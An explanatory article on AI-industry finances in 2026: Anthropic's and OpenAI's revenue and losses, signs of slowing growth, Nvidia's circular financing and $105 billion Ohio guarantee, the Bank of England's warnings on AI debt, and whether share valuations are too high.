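The figures for Anthropic come from its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI is private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks. The main sources on OpenAI are *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

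| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion in the third quarter | About $50 billion a year, at November's rate |
| Recent growth | 47% in a quarter, down from 144% in the one before | Roughly none in two months |
| Quarterly operating loss | $567 million | $13.5 billion |
| Money available | $146.6 billion, including a credit line | $130 billion |
| Spending ahead | $895.4 billion in commitments | Not public; it expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 |

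The two revenue figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners and treats the partners' share as a cost, whereas OpenAI leaves more of that share out, according to *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好* (赵, 2026). OpenAI's figure is also annualised, which usually means multiplying revenue from a short period to estimate a full year's. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

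Anthropic offers the best evidence that selling AI can pay. A year earlier its quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, so it had grown about twelvefold, and it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The loss that followed was small for a company of its size. Anthropic blamed it mainly on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. (Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes.)

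The commitments are more worrying. An earlier version of the prospectus listed at least $518 billion of them over ten years, about 80 per cent of which Anthropic could not cancel, according to 赵. If the newer total of $895.4 billion also covers ten years, it averages about $90 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so its revenue must grow substantially just to cover the commitments, though by much less than it did over the past year.

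OpenAI is losing more money and has stopped growing, at least for now. Its November revenue was about 20 per cent below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Forlini. It was also having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. If it really has $130 billion and keeps spending $45 billion a year, it can last almost three years without raising more. That makes a sudden collapse unlikely, though its losses could grow as new data centres open.

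OpenAI told Fortune that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. It added that the world was still in "the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential, much as Huang argued. Both statements about growth can be true, because a strong third quarter could have come before a flat October and November.

### Is the whole market slowing?

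OpenAI's troubles are weak evidence of a bubble if its customers are simply moving to rivals, which also need chips for their data centres. Forlini reported that GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, had disappointed some early users, while new models from Google and Amazon had done well.

But Anthropic has slowed as well. Henry Blodget, who became famous as an internet analyst during the dot-com boom, argued in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026) that the company had barely grown between July and September. Quarterly totals can hide this, because if revenue rises quickly until July and then stays level, the third quarter will still be much better than the second.

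赵 reported a calculation suggesting that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from an average of about 33 per cent a month in the first seven months of the year to about 3.4 per cent a month in August and September. Annualised revenue was $65 billion at the end of July, which implies about $5.4 billion for that month. Subtracting this from a third-quarter total of $16.8 billion leaves $11.4 billion for August and September. Using the final total of $17 billion instead gives growth of about 4.5 per cent a month.

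Growth of 4.5 per cent a month is still about 70 per cent a year, which almost any other company would welcome. Whether it is enough depends on what Anthropic's investors and lenders have assumed. The estimate could also change depending on what the July figure measured.

Falling prices are part of the explanation. Anthropic said price cuts and discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. 赵 cited data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software to businesses, showing that customers were using more AI while spending the same or less on it. Some of the work was moving to cheaper open models. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), which drew on Ramp's records from more than 85,000 American businesses, found that spending by the heaviest spenders had peaked in July.

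The figures suggest a weakness in Huang's case, though they cover only a few months and Ramp's customers are not a perfect sample of the world. Demand for tokens can grow quickly while the revenue from them does not, and operators need that revenue to pay for chips. Huang could reply that newer hardware makes each token cheaper to produce, so a lower price need not mean a lower profit. That is a fair answer for an operator buying Vera Rubin in 2026, but less help to one still paying for the previous generation.

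According to 赵's account of a Goldman Sachs note, the technology investor Brad Gerstner suggested that the case for AI shares would weaken unless the leading laboratories raised their combined annualised revenue from about $100 billion in July to between $180 billion and $200 billion by the end of the year. If its autumn trend continued, Anthropic would reach about $89 billion. Adding OpenAI's $50 billion gives $139 billion, well short of the target. The target is one investor's judgement, and missing it would not prove a bubble, but it shows how much growth some supporters of the boom were counting on.

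### How can a supplier finance its own sales?

In circular financing, a supplier funds or guarantees its own customers. In the simplest case, Nvidia invests $1 billion in a company that spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia then reports $1 billion of sales, although no money has come in from anyone else. The deal may still pay off if the customer later earns enough from its own users. If it doesn't, Nvidia has traded chips for worthless shares, and its earlier sales made demand look stronger than it was.

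Nvidia's largest arrangement of this kind is more complicated. It concerns a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, which a company called SB Energy will build and own. OpenAI is the tenant. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, describes the terms, and the money should move roughly as follows:

1. SB Energy raises money to build the data centres. Nvidia promises that the finished buildings will keep a certain value, which should make lenders more willing to take part.
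2. OpenAI, or a company financing it, fills the buildings with Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia is the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the site, so it receives this money as revenue.
3. OpenAI sells AI services to its customers and pays rent to SB Energy under a 20-year lease. When its own income is too low, the rent has to come from its investors.
4. SB Energy uses the rent to repay its lenders. Nvidia also owns part of SB Energy, so it benefits if the project makes a profit.

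Nvidia has to pay only if OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent. Even then, SB Energy must first look for another tenant at the same rent, and if it can't find one, it must try to sell the building. If Nvidia has guaranteed a building at $10 billion and SB Energy can get only $6 billion for it, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. OpenAI has agreed to repay anything Nvidia spends this way, but if OpenAI is insolvent, Nvidia may not recover much.

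### Did Nvidia guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI?

It did not. The figure comes from reports in July, when the companies were still negotiating. Nvidia was then considering a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus and $350 billion of financing for chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Critics called the plan circular.

The agreement Nvidia signed on 17 August is capped at $105 billion. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, also reported that the company had cut its initial commitment from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. The smaller sum covers an initial 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. Nvidia has an option on another 3.75 gigawatts and can extend its guarantee to the whole campus, so its exposure could rise again.

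The signed terms also changed Nvidia's guarantee, which now backs the value of the buildings instead of OpenAI's rent. A building with a large power connection should be useful to other tenants and will outlast several generations of chips. This answers part of the critics' complaint, because Nvidia is not simply paying its customer's bills.

Nvidia's guarantees could cost it at most $118 billion in total, and it had paid nothing under them by 25 October, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia therefore cannot have guaranteed the other $350 billion that was under discussion in July. The guarantees take effect gradually as construction proceeds. Nvidia's net income was $65.3 billion in a single quarter, and at that rate it could pay the full amount from less than two quarters' profit.

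Nvidia would probably have to pay at a bad time, however, because OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak. New tenants would then be hard to find, and the buildings would be worth less. Nvidia's own sales would also be falling, leaving less profit to pay for a guarantee that looks cheap while business is good.

Shilov put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion in November. Much of that is presumably for manufacturing, memory and other parts that Nvidia needs for its growing production. If customers suddenly cut their orders, Nvidia might have to pay for components it could not use.

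Circular deals account for only a small part of Nvidia's revenue so far. The Ohio campus is a future project, and even the whole $118 billion roughly equals one quarter's sales. Nvidia's past investments in its customers probably helped some of them buy more chips, but companies like Meta and Amazon do not need its money. The more serious problem is that these deals tie companies together, so trouble at OpenAI can spread to its landlord, its landlord's lenders and its chip supplier at once.

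### The Bank of England's warning

In September, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that concentrated and intertwined investment in AI could lead to a correction, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that stress in one part of the financial system had become more likely to spread to another.

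The large cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Chipmakers and data-centre operators were borrowing too, and together the three groups were raising more than the British government. The Bank of England expected their financing needs to grow in 2027 and thought the AI boom might be pushing up interest rates around the world.

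*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Bank had put the total exposure of six companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, at just over $4 trillion. That total adds existing debt to leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, some of which may never cost the companies anything, so it is not a forecast of losses.

The Bank said that AI investment had supported economic growth and that Britain's financial system had been resilient, and it did not call AI a bubble. The $305 billion was only about 8 per cent of the bonds that financially strong companies were issuing worldwide.

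Heavy borrowing is normal for infrastructure. Almost all of a toll road's cost comes before the first driver pays, and nobody calls it a bubble if the tolls later cover the loan. Debt becomes dangerous when the income is uncertain or when the asset wears out before the borrower has paid for it. AI data centres have both problems to some degree. Their buildings and power connections may last for decades, but the chips may not, and nobody knows what a token will sell for in 2030.

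Microsoft could lose money on a data centre and still repay its bonds from the profits of its other products. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, has much less other income to cover such a loss. Blodget wrote that CoreWeave and similar companies had borrowed tens of billions of dollars, assuming that demand would grow for years at rates far above most forecasts. Rising interest rates were making that debt more expensive just as growth in AI revenue seemed to be slowing.

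### Are share prices too high?

The Bank's report also warned that share prices still looked high on some measures, despite recent falls, and depended heavily on technology companies earning the profits investors expected from AI, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026).

Nvidia is a poor example of this. By 4 December, its shares had fallen 25 per cent since the start of the year and more than 36 per cent in six months, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Testimony*. They began 2026 at about $187, so they were down to around $140. Nvidia earned $2.70 a share in its October quarter, or $10.80 at an annual rate, so investors were paying only about 13 times its annual earnings. That is remarkably low for a company whose revenue had just doubled.

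One explanation is that investors did not expect those earnings to last. Even a low multiple of very high profits can be too much to pay if the profits come from a temporary boom. But Nvidia also had troubles of its own, including the upheaval in its leadership and questions from Congress about smuggled chips, so the fall cannot be attributed to doubts about AI alone.

The market's reaction on 4 December shows how hard it is to separate these causes. Nvidia's shares fell nearly 8 per cent that day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq was down 2.4 per cent in the afternoon. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) gave two reasons: the report about OpenAI's missed revenue targets, and another that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing. CoreWeave, which had no part in the filing, fell 12 per cent, so the OpenAI news probably caused some of the decline.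 Yet Anthropic's shares were roughly flat, and if investors had thought demand for AI as a whole was failing, they should have sold those too.

Anthropic's price is much harder to justify than Nvidia's. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Landymore, and by 4 December its shares were trading 45 per cent above their initial price. That made the company worth about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

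Suppose Anthropic eventually keeps a quarter of its revenue as profit and investors value it at 25 times that profit, both of which would be good results for a mature company. To be worth $2.2 trillion, it would need revenue of about $350 billion a year, five times its level in the third quarter. Investors would also expect a return for the years they spent waiting, so it would actually need more. Anthropic has grown faster than this before, but the price leaves little room for lower token prices, strong competition or a few years of merely good growth.

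### The best case for each side

The critics could be right even if demand for AI keeps growing. A company that borrowed on the assumption that its revenue would double every year can fail if revenue grows by only 40 per cent, because its interest payments and chip orders are fixed. It would then cancel whatever orders it could and sell or rent out its computing cheaply. That would lower the prices other operators could charge, some of which have also borrowed, and Nvidia would lose sales at the same time as its guarantees came due. The slowing growth Blodget points to could therefore cause losses that spread through the connections between companies that concern the Bank. No default on that scale had happened by early December, but companies had already made the commitments that could lead to one.

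Huang's best reply is that the critics are treating one slow autumn as a trend. Anthropic's sales had grown twelvefold in a year, old chips were becoming more expensive to rent, and most of Nvidia's revenue came from buyers outside the AI laboratories. Kress, who knows more about customers' orders than any outside critic, told analysts in November that it was "business as usual" and raised her forecast. If AI systems keep taking over valuable work, today's data centres could look too small in a few years, as Huang's talk of tens of trillions of dollars implies.

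Kress's forecast is strong evidence about Nvidia's sales in 2027, because many customers have already committed to buy, but it is weaker evidence about whether those purchases will prove worthwhile. A bubble is most likely in the valuations of the AI laboratories and the debts of the companies that rent computing to them, which depend most on future growth. Nvidia sells to both groups, and an order adds the same amount to its revenue whether or not the customer is overextended.
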